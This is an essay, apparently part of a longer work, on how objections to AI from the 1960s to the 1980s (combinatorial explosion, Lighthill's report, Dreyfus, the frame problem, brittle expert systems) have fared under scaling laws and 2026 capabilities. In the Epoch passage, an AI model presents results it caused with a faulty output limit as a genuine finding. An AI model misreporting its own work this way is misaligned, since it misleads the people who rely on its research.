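Minsky and Papert had grounds for their pessimism. They reported that perceptrons did well on very simple problems but got worse quickly as the problems became harder, and that making the machines bigger usually helped little. In 1969 there was no collection of a million labelled photographs, and no computer that could have used one. Training the 2012 network took roughly 5 × 10^17 arithmetic operations. The fastest computer of 1969 typically managed about ten million a second, so the training would have taken more than 1,500 years. A reader's comment on *The Perceptron Controversy*, a LessWrong essay, argues that special-purpose hardware would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon.

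Limited computing power explains why neural networks weren't useful in 1970, but not why backpropagation took so long to catch on. Training a network to compute exclusive or takes at most a few hundred thousand arithmetic operations, which the IBM computer in Rosenblatt's 1958 demonstration could have done in minutes. The field lacked the idea of using units whose output varies smoothly and passing errors backwards through the network, and more people working on the problem might have found it sooner.

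The doubters were therefore right that a large perceptron would have been a waste of money. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, still thought so when Olazaran interviewed him. Keeping a few small groups going would have been cheap, since the office's grants were typically $40,000 to $50,000. But the office would have had to choose which groups to keep. Marvin Denicoff, who also worked there, told Olazaran he had often heard researchers say that they would have succeeded with one more year or one more million dollars.

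## The technical grounds for caution in the 1970s and 1980s

By the early 1970s, people who doubted AI could cite missed deadlines, but they also had specific reasons to think that programs that worked on small problems would fail on large ones. They were mostly right about the programs of the time.

Those programs were mainly symbolic, meaning they reasoned from facts and rules written by programmers. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart contrast this logic-based school with a rival that simulated networks of neurons and relied on learning and statistics. Only an objection to machines in general would apply regardless of method. Objections to hand-written rules may not apply to neural networks, and objections to slow computers may not apply to fast ones.

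### Combinatorial explosion

A program that plays chess by looking ahead has to consider each of its own moves, every reply to each one, every answer to those replies, and so on. If there are *n* choices at each step and the program looks *r* steps ahead, it faces this many paths:

*n^r*

A chess position typically offers about 30 legal moves. The table shows how long a computer would take to check every path at 1,000 paths a second, and at a million times that speed.

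| Steps ahead | Paths | Time at 1,000 a second | Time at 1 billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 1 second | A millionth of a second |
| 4 | 810,000 | 14 minutes | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 6 | 729 million | 8 days | Under a second |
| 8 | 656 billion | 21 years | 11 minutes |
| 10 | 590 trillion | 19,000 years | 7 days |

This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. A computer that is a thousand times faster can search only about two steps further. The same growth occurs when a program searches for a proof by combining axioms in every possible way.

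Programmers used heuristics, which are rules of thumb about where to look, to limit the explosion. The Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham gave the example of a traveller from Cambridge to Edinburgh who starts by going to London, which usually works but isn't always best. If a heuristic cuts 30 chess moves to the five most promising, looking ten steps ahead means checking about 10 million paths, which even the slow computer can do in under three hours.

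The heuristic may discard the best move. Giving up the queen is nearly always a blunder, so a chess program can save time by ignoring queen sacrifices, but it will then miss the rare sacrifice that wins the game. Allen Newell suggested having the program occasionally consider queen sacrifices at random. Dreyfus objected that it should consider them when the position makes them relevant, and nobody knew how to write a rule for that.

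### Lighthill's survey

Britain's Science Research Council paid for most of the country's AI research, and by 1972 the researchers wanted expensive American computers. The council asked for an outsider's opinion from Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids. He spent two months reading and talking to people in the field. The council published his survey with replies from four other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

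Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, writes that the council gave Lighthill "quite a strong steer" about what it expected him to find. That is a good reason not to rely on his authority, but his technical arguments can be checked without it. He divided AI into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation.** These machines replace people at a particular task, such as reading printed characters.
- **C, computer-based study of the central nervous system.** Researchers build models of the brain or mind and compare them with experiments.
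- **B, the bridge between them, or "building robots".** These programs imitate human abilities without doing useful work. Lighthill included chess programs here, and robots that stacked blocks.

He found respectable but disappointing progress in A and C, and very little in B. Since B was supposed to unite A and C, he doubted that AI was a single field.

Lighthill attributed the disappointments mainly to researchers' failure to recognise what the combinatorial explosion implied. He wrote that problem-solving programs worked only when programmers had put in a great deal of human knowledge about the subject. His best example was Dendral, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements and drew on a careful study of the chemistry. General-purpose problem-solving programs had always disappointed. After 25 years of work, the best chess programs played like experienced members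 of an English county club, and masters beat them easily.

Lighthill also used the track-record argument. Respected scientists had written to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He thought it wise to check how earlier predictions had turned out as well as to consider the prospects for the new ones, so the record supplemented his technical argument.

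His own forecasts did well on general intelligence and badly on some narrower tasks. He reported that most people who had studied the work thought it unrealistic to expect general systems that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge before 2000, and none appeared by then. He also wrote that recognising handwriting seemed "completely out of reach", but by the late 1990s neural networks were reading cheques.

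### Programs that worked on a table top

Some researchers had recently become more hopeful because of Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis at MIT. Winograd had written a program that conversed in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. It stacked them on command, queried ambiguous or impossible instructions, and answered questions about what it had done.

Lighthill admired the thesis but argued that its success depended on the table-top world being small. The instruction "put the pyramid on the block in the box" could refer to a pyramid that is already on a block, or to a block that is already in the box. A program with a complete list of the objects and their positions can check which of these exists. There are 90 ways for one object to be on top of another when there are ten objects, and about 100 million when there are 10,000. A conversation about ordinary life also involves people,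 motives and events that nobody has listed.

According to Lighthill, a large computer running very sophisticated software could only just hold a slow conversation about the blocks. He expected any attempt to extend the method to a much wider subject to fail because of the combinatorial explosion.

In the longest reply, the psychologist Stuart Sutherland argued that Winograd had built on ten years of other people's work and that progress was speeding up. Events at MIT soon supported Lighthill's view. Muehlhauser quotes Danny Hillis, who visited the AI laboratory there as a first-year student in 1974 and found it growing explosively. When Hillis joined it a few years later, he recalled, "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that", and the methods didn't seem to work on larger problems. Daniel Crevier, who wrote a history of the field, reached the same conclusion about the experiments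 of the 1960s and early 1970s.

### The replies and the televised debate

Sutherland thought the letter B should stand for basic research, whose aim was to find the principles behind intelligent behaviour in any creature or machine. He said researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and used heuristics for that reason. Nobody could yet tell how much heuristics would help, so Lighthill's pessimism on this point seemed to him "almost an act of faith".

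Sutherland also defended robots, arguing that a researcher who types in a description of a scene has already done much of the work of seeing it, often without noticing. Researchers discovered how messy most images are only when they connected machines to the real world. Donald Michie, who led the work at Edinburgh, compared robots to the wind tunnels in which engineers test theories of flight. He also complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans.

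The respondents were divided over Lighthill's report. Needham basically agreed with him and called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label". Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who also worked at Edinburgh, thought the main scientific value of AI lay in what it could teach people about human thought. Even Sutherland said much British work was about seven years behind the main American laboratories.

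In June 1973 Lighthill argued his case before an audience at the Royal Institution in London, with Michie, John McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory also taking part. The BBC's listing for the broadcast has the title *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*. McCarthy's notes for it survive as *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), and they show the case he planned to make:

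- AI studies the mechanisms of intelligence separately from their uses and from how brains carry them out. Lighthill's categories had no place for this, so he couldn't see the point of the experiments.
- Chess is to AI what the fruit fly is to genetics. "Would Lighthill advocate doing genetics on elephants?"
- Making machines as intelligent as people may take a long time, so 25 years is too soon to call the field a failure.

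Lighthill had speculated, not very seriously, that men build robots to make up for being unable to give birth. McCarthy said it might be more fruitful to psychoanalyse the decision to have an expert on fluids judge AI.

McCarthy also planned to admit that the public had "legitimate beefs". Too many researchers were satisfied with making a computer do something new and learned little about why it worked. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he called this the "look ma, no hands" disease. John Pierce had made much the same complaint about speech recognition in 1969.

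McCarthy's best answer to Lighthill in the review is that Lighthill had missed a harder problem than search. Before a program can use knowledge about the world, researchers have to find a way to represent that knowledge in a computer, and they were struggling to do this even for very limited subjects. This corrects Lighthill's diagnosis but adds to the reasons for caution. McCarthy had also bet the chess master David Levy £250 that chess programs would be much better by 1978, and he lost. Britain's academic establishment took almost a decade to regain its confidence in AI.

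### Common sense and the frame problem

In 1958 McCarthy proposed a program with common sense. According to *A historical anecdote from 1958, because I like history of computing*, a post on an AI forum, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel replied that no program could take any given problem and sort all the facts in the universe into relevant and irrelevant ones.

Dreyfus later illustrated the difficulty with a bet on a horse race. Usually a bettor needs to consider only the horse's age, its jockey and its past results. But occasionally something else decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A program that checks every fact that might matter will never finish, and one that checks only a fixed list will sometimes miss the decisive one.

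A related difficulty, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named the frame problem in 1969, is how to represent what doesn't change when something happens. If a robot carries a cup to the desk, a person assumes that the walls are still white and the door is still shut. A program that uses strict logic can't infer either fact unless a programmer has added statements that moving a cup doesn't affect the walls or the door. If the program has 200 facts about the room and 50 possible actions, covering every combination could take up to 10,000 such statements.

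A blanket rule that moving a cup changes nothing else would be wrong, because the coffee in it moves too. Logicians later found much shorter ways to state what stays the same, but these didn't specify which facts a program should consider.

Bar-Hillel set the standard too high, since people don't sort all the facts in the universe either, and they lose bets as a result. Dreyfus even allowed that a machine using only the obvious facts might do better than the average person who predicts races for a living. A useful program only had to choose relevant facts about as well as a person. Symbolic programs fell well short because programmers had to anticipate what might matter.

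### Dreyfus's tree and the moon

Dreyfus wrote his critique for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Brey (2001) recounts that RAND recruited him through his brother, who worked there, to evaluate its AI research. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) found that researchers in game playing, problem solving and translation had all had dramatic early success with easy tasks, announced that much more was coming, and then got stuck.

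One of Dreyfus's examples was Herbert Gelernter's program for proving theorems in school geometry. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. In 1965 Dreyfus called this prediction totally discredited. Another example was the chess program written by Newell, Herbert Simon and a colleague, which lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960.

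Two AI researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus wrote that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward reaching the moon. Each branch brings the climber closer to the moon, but no amount of climbing will get him there.

The comparison doesn't prove anything about AI unless there is a reason to think that its methods run out as trees do. Dreyfus offered one. A good chess player notices that a rook is undefended without checking each piece in turn, and people understand a sentence without first settling the exact meaning of every word. A program had to have everything spelled out. He therefore divided intelligent activity into four areas:

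| Area | Examples | What Dreyfus expected from digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Looking up words in a dictionary | Success |
| Simple formal problems | Noughts and crosses, basic logic | Success |
| Complex formal problems | Chess, difficult proofs | Limited success |
| Informal activity | Natural language, riddles, recognising distorted patterns | Failure |

This was a good description of what rule-based programs could do, and it remained one for decades. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics but ended up thinking Dreyfus had been largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers had hardly responded to Dreyfus's arguments and had often misrepresented them when they did. Seymour Papert's draft reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, has a chapter called "Liars?", mostly about whether Dreyfus had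 been fair to Simon.

Dreyfus went too far when he extended his criticism from rules to digital computers in general. He wrote that there would "always be games that people can win and machines cannot", and that informal activity was "totally intractable" for digital computers. Deep Blue became stronger than any human chess player by searching about 200 million positions a second, the kind of brute force Dreyfus thought was nearing its limit. The statistical programs that later learned to translate also ran on ordinary digital computers.

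He granted that a digital computer could in principle imitate a brain by solving the equations for its chemistry. He thought this was impractical because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long, so he looked to non-digital machines. But a computer can also learn from examples, without hand-written rules or a copy of the brain's chemistry, as Frank Rosenblatt's simulated perceptron had begun to do in 1958.

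Muehlhauser points out that when Dreyfus said something was impossible for a "digital computer", he often meant one programmed with explicit rules. Most of his claims hold up on that reading, but they don't establish a limit on AI in general.

### The rise and fall of expert systems

The people who built expert systems had learned the lesson Lighthill drew from Dendral. They stopped trying to build general problem solvers and instead gave each system detailed knowledge of one narrow job. This worked very well for about ten years.

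The first commercially successful expert system was R1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure customers' orders for computers. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Two years later, DEC had 40 expert systems in use. The chemical company DuPont had 100 in use, which were saving it an estimated $10 million a year, and 500 more in development. Nearly every large American corporation had its own AI group.

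In 1981 the Japanese government announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies responded by forming a research consortium, and Britain's Alvey programme restored the funding the government had cut after Lighthill's survey.

Some people saw the limits early. In 1982 a writer in *Fortune* warned of the "first-step fallacy" of seeing a simple program work and concluding that a useful, intelligent machine will follow. In 1984 the same writer reported that two leading AI researchers, Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, thought expert systems mostly used 20-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. The writer predicted that these systems would improve on human experts in only a few very specialised jobs.

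Cost was one reason the market collapsed. The interviews that supplied the rules took a long time, and specialists often can't explain how they reach a decision. The rules were also brittle, meaning that they failed abruptly in unforeseen situations. For example, a rule might add a cabinet to an order whenever the customer buys a disk drive and the existing cabinets are full. If the company started selling a drive that fits inside the computer, the program would keep adding unneeded cabinets, and it would have no general knowledge of drives or cabinets that could reveal the mistake.

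Someone therefore had to keep rewriting the rules, and the work became harder as systems grew. In a system with 1,000 rules, 499,500 pairs might conflict, and adding one more rule creates another 1,000 pairs. R1 grew to thousands of rules, and DEC's engineers had to change many of them every year as the company's products changed. This maintenance was worth paying for when a program saved $40 million a year, but few companies had another job as valuable and as well defined.

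Cheaper hardware also caused part of the crash. Several companies sold expensive computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language most American AI researchers used. In the late 1980s, ordinary workstations became able to run the same programs for much less, and the specialised machines lost their market. This hurt investors in AI, but it isn't evidence of whether expert systems worked. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992, after Japan had spent roughly $400 million, without producing the intelligent computers it had promised.

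R1 did what DEC needed. The mistake was to think that thousands of programs like it would add up to a general intelligence, or that most expert work could be reduced to rules as easily as computer configuration had been.

### Machines, methods and hardware

The critics often stated their objections more broadly than their evidence allowed. The table separates the objections by what the evidence was actually about.

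| Objection | What the evidence concerned | Could a new method remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every possibility takes too long | Machines in general, if they search blindly | Only by giving the machine a better idea of where to look |
| Table-top programs don't extend to the real world | The symbolic method, and partly the small computers of the day | Yes |
| Nobody can write down all of common sense, or everything an action leaves unchanged | The symbolic method | Yes, if the machine can acquire the knowledge in another way |
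| Programs can't pick out relevant facts or cope with ambiguity | The symbolic method, though Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus made broader claims | Yes |
| Expert systems cost too much to build and maintain | The symbolic method | Yes, if nobody has to write the rules |
| Expert systems fail in unforeseen situations | The symbolic method | Perhaps, but a new method could be brittle for its own reasons |

The combinatorial explosion is the only one of these grounds that applies to every machine, because it follows from arithmetic. McCarthy thought it applied to people as well, since playing chess seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors". But people play chess well while considering few positions, so the explosion shows that an intelligent system needs good guidance about what to consider, not that intelligence is impossible. In the 1970s, programmers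 had to supply most of that guidance by hand.

Someone who doubted symbolic AI in 1975 was therefore right, and for good technical reasons. Those reasons were much weaker grounds for doubting a system that learned from examples, just as Minsky and Papert's proof about single-layer networks showed little about deeper ones. But a new method that avoids an old objection may still not work. A network trained on thousands of past orders would not need anyone to write a rule about cabinets, but its makers would still have to test how it handled a disk drive unlike any in those orders.

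## What scaling changed and what it left unsolved

The critics of the 1970s blamed AI's troubles mostly on its methods, but the roboticist Hans Moravec put more of the blame on its computers. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990. Over the same period, a typical AI program had only about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) to run on, because the field had started on some of the largest machines in the world and gradually moved to cheaper ones.

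Moravec also thought that computing power decided which methods worked. At 1 MIPS, the best vision programs were carefully written by hand. At 100 MIPS, programs had so many settings that a learning procedure could adjust them better than a programmer. Programs for reading print went the same way, from hand-built detectors for parts of letters to systems that learned everything from examples. If Moravec was right, the hand-written rules that the critics attacked were partly a consequence of slow machines.

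### A forecast from computing power

Moravec estimated how much power a machine would need to match a person:

1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS.

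As a check, he worked out that Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov might plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is weak because nobody had measured that fraction.

In 1998 he predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second, before 2030. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, can do roughly 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second. Instructions and arithmetic operations aren't quite the same unit, but the forecast has done well.

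Moravec's critics pointed out that a computer could match the brain's power without matching its abilities. In comments published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), Robin Hanson asked whether progress was supposed to depend on the speed of the typical researcher's computer. If it did, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest would speed it up. AI companies have since tried something close to giving a few researchers supercomputers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months.

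Moravec had a long record of hardware prices and a rough impression of what programs could do at each level of computing power, but no formula connecting the two.

### The loss formula

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. A probability of 100% gives a loss of 0, and 14% gives a loss of about 2. Developers average the loss over a large amount of text.

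In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the average loss falls along smooth curves as models, training texts and computing budgets grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

*L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β*

*N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because nobody can fully predict what people will write next. The second term is the added loss from too small a model, and the third is the added loss from too little text.

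Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the constants as *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, α = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Hoffmann's team had trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model the formula gives:

*L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974*

Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, or roughly 6 × 10^23 for Chinchilla. The table compares Chinchilla with two hypothetical models.

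| Parameters | Tokens | Computing, relative to Chinchilla | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 350 billion | 1 | 0.0503 | 0.1248 | 1.992 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.886 |

The first two models took the same amount of compute to train, but the larger one does worse because it was trained on too little text. A compute budget is best divided when 1% more parameters would lower the loss as much as 1% more text. For Chinchilla, either would lower it by about 0.0003. For the larger model, extra text would help more than twice as much as extra parameters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this balance in general and shows that, because the exponents for parameters and text are nearly equal, the best ratio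 stays near 20 tokens of text per parameter as budgets grow.

The third model uses 100 times as much computing as Chinchilla, and its loss is less than 5% lower. More than half of the avoidable loss is gone, but each further reduction takes more computing than the last.

### What later work corrected

The early papers got important details wrong. Kaplan's team had advised spending most of a growing budget on larger models, and developers followed a similar policy. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was trained on only about 1.7 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the mistake to extrapolating from the early stages of training. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes it to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. They left out those that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model. According to *Algorithmic progress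 in language models* (2024), switching to Hoffmann's advice cut the computing needed by a factor of between 1.75 and 4, with the largest savings for the largest models.

Hoffmann's team had made a mistake too. Their published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although they had trained Chinchilla with 20. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from a graph in the paper and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. The paper had also rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changed the data penalty by about 13%. The corrected formula agrees with the ratio of 20 that Hoffmann's team had found by two other methods.

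That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed *training* budget. A company that expects millions of people to use its model will often train a smaller one on far more text, because a small model is cheaper to run.

### Measured trends and hunches

Herbert Simon extrapolated from a handful of programs, and nobody could have worked out from his predictions how much better those programs should be a year later. The loss formula, by contrast, predicts a model's loss before anyone trains it. Hoffmann's team fitted theirs mainly to models of up to 16 billion parameters, then used their findings to design a model more than four times as large. That model outperformed a DeepMind model that had four times as many parameters and was trained with a similar amount of computing power.

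Outsiders could also find the mistakes. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's scaling curve without having to judge his honesty or good sense, and one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed what had gone wrong. Nobody could have checked in this way Minsky's 1967 conviction that AI would be largely solved within a generation, because it didn't rest on a fitted curve.

Enthusiasts can keep announcing AGI after a method has stalled, but measured loss would have stopped falling if larger models had stopped learning more. Loss kept falling, which is evidence about the method, but the evidence covers only what researchers measured and the range they tested.

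### Why loss doesn't predict a particular ability

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and an important ability may affect very little of that text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that goes from giving those answers a 1% probability to giving them 99% has learned to add, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.0005, which is too little to notice in the overall curve.

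Abilities can also appear suddenly while the underlying skill improves smoothly, as when a task takes 20 steps and a mistake at any of them ruins the result.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of finishing the task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

*Agentic Large Language Models* discusses "emergent" abilities and inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse at certain tasks. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) calls loss an imperfect proxy for performance, which is why developers also test models on tasks.

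The formula also covers only the first stage of training. Developers now put much of their effort into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to good ones. In its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI attributes the model to investments in both stages. So nobody can use Hoffmann's formula to predict the year of AGI from a future budget. Judging how the old objections have fared requires looking at what the systems do.

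### Search

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and it also covers a more general version of the conjecture.

Even a shortened version posted five days later has 76,000 lines. If each line had only two choices, the number of possible proofs would have nearly 23,000 digits, so nobody could have found this one by trying them all. The combinatorial explosion Lighthill wrote about remains, but a machine can now learn where to look instead of following hand-written rules of thumb.

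The result also doesn't depend on trusting an AI company. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers certified the proof within a day:

- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the proof and got the same exported file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that it proves that statement and not some easier one.
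- Several checking programs by different people accepted it. Two of these come with their own proofs that they can't accept a false one.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran their own checks and found no errors, so even a reader who thinks everyone at Anthropic exaggerates should believe the theorem.

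Mathematics is unusually well suited to this sort of search because a program can immediately check whether a step is valid. Claude could also build on a library of theorems that people had written over many years, and Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". There is no such check for a decision like whether to open a branch in Leeds. The search objection has therefore failed where machines can test answers quickly, but has only weakened elsewhere.

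People are still working out why the proof works. The second draft of Rubinstein's guide to it, written with three AI systems, ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements it didn't prove. The Lean proof has no such gaps. But McCarthy's old complaint, that researchers made a computer do something new and learned little from it, will apply here until someone finishes the explanation.

### Common sense and language

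Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus argued that a program would never pick out what matters from everything it might consider. Language models now do this routinely in conversation. If told that somebody carried a cup of coffee to a desk, a model will assume that the coffee moved and the walls stayed the same colour, although no programmer wrote a rule about either. Models also cope with requests that specify almost nothing. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), the management scholar Ethan Mollick describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for "the most impressive thing" he could share with his readers. It produced a video that he judged close to a human expert's work.

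The objection no longer holds for ordinary language, but something like it still applies to longer pieces of work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A competent research assistant would probably have suspected the set-up first. GPT-6 Astra had all the facts it needed but overlooked the importance of the output limit, much as Dreyfus's bettor overlooks the horse's allergy.

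### Hand-built knowledge

A language model gets most of its knowledge from text that people wrote for other reasons, so nobody has to write rules for it. The old objection to the cost of expert systems therefore no longer applies to the basic method. Moravec anticipated this change in his 1998 replies to critics, where he said that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made a giant mistake in trying to reach full intelligence by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". He thought the rest was unconscious and would take enormous amounts of computing and accumulated knowledge.

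People still deliberately supply some knowledge, such as the expert-written answers that LeCun mentions. But these answers improve a system that already works across many subjects, whereas R1 had only the knowledge its engineers put in.

Brittleness has only partly gone away. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged" because it matches experts in some parts of a job but falls well behind people in others, though he says the gaps are no longer simple errors. The leading models also have different strengths. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed an Anthropic model in software engineering. This unevenness is a much milder weakness than a program's inability to tell a disk drive from a cabinet, but it is harder to predict.

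### Toy problems

Lighthill thought the blocks-world program worked only because its world was tiny. The evaluation group METR now measures how far models have moved beyond such problems with "time horizons". It times skilled people on software tasks, then finds how long the tasks that a model completes half the time take those people. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later.

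The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and had often guessed how long they would take a person. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found another problem. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. A graph that treats them as equal steps is misleading about the early years. This makes it risky to extend the trend to tasks that take people a month, but if anything the recent gains are more impressive than the early ones.

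By November, the tests had become too easy, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the abilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One alternative is to measure how much a model helps people. In a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. The trial was small and covered only one task, but both groups had AI help, and the two models were only months apart.

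The toy-problem objection, as Lighthill stated it, no longer holds for software or mathematics. Programs can now work for hours on somebody else's code, for example. But in both subjects nearly everything relevant is on the computer, which is not true of most jobs.

### Epoch's test on its own work

In an October round of testing, Epoch's researchers gave six models 11 tasks that its own staff do, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). People graded the results against the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

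Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces if an employee had submitted it, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done. The models may have met the easier requirements, such as suggesting a promising research direction, and missed harder ones, such as turning it into a workable experiment. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

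*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test in November with newer models, and again none met the staff standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on this work and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that asking them to check their own work won't be enough.

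This is the best evidence here for the sceptics, because it explains how models can get the top score on every test while employers still need their staff. Hong and colleagues give three general reasons for that gap: test designers often aim to distinguish new models from old ones rather than compare them with people, they choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the tests.

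But the test is biased towards tasks that models fail. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and now partly automates that job. If it removes each task that a model masters, the models will always fail everything that is left. The test also covers just one organisation, with demanding staff. In November, two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor at analysing a data centre, and if the two rounds are comparable, the best average rose by 17 points in about a month. An employer in December 2026 still couldn't hand over these tasks unsupervised, but it would be rash to plan on that lasting.

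### Few examples and physical work

Critics have long said that neural networks need huge numbers of examples to learn what people learn from a few. This is still true of training. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words, which would take a person some 8,000 years to read without a break.

Once trained, however, models can learn new things quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored below 1%. Greg Kamradt of the foundation, quoted in OpenAI's announcement, says GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Results depend on the software around the model. With the standard set-up, the later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, and *Fable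 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives 79% for Fable 5.2. These systems therefore do more than repeat their training data, but they still can't pick up a house style from examples, as in the Epoch test.

Physical work has changed least. Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that rising computer power slowly floods. Arithmetic, in the lowlands, flooded first. Chess and theorem-proving were in the foothills, and the highest peaks were moving about, coordinating hand and eye, and dealing with other people. In 1998 he expected the water to cover those peaks by about 2048. Machines now prove famous theorems, while Brooks is still waiting for a robot that can bring in a parcel, so Moravec's picture fits the present unevenness well.

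Developers can't scale robots as they scaled language models, because the internet contains thirty years of people's writing but no comparable record of the forces they apply with their fingertips. Mollick's working definition of AGI leaves out physical work, and he admits that it also leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. AGI may be very near under a definition like that, but it could be a good deal further off under OpenAI's, which refers to most economically valuable work.

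### "Every generation thought its method was the last step"

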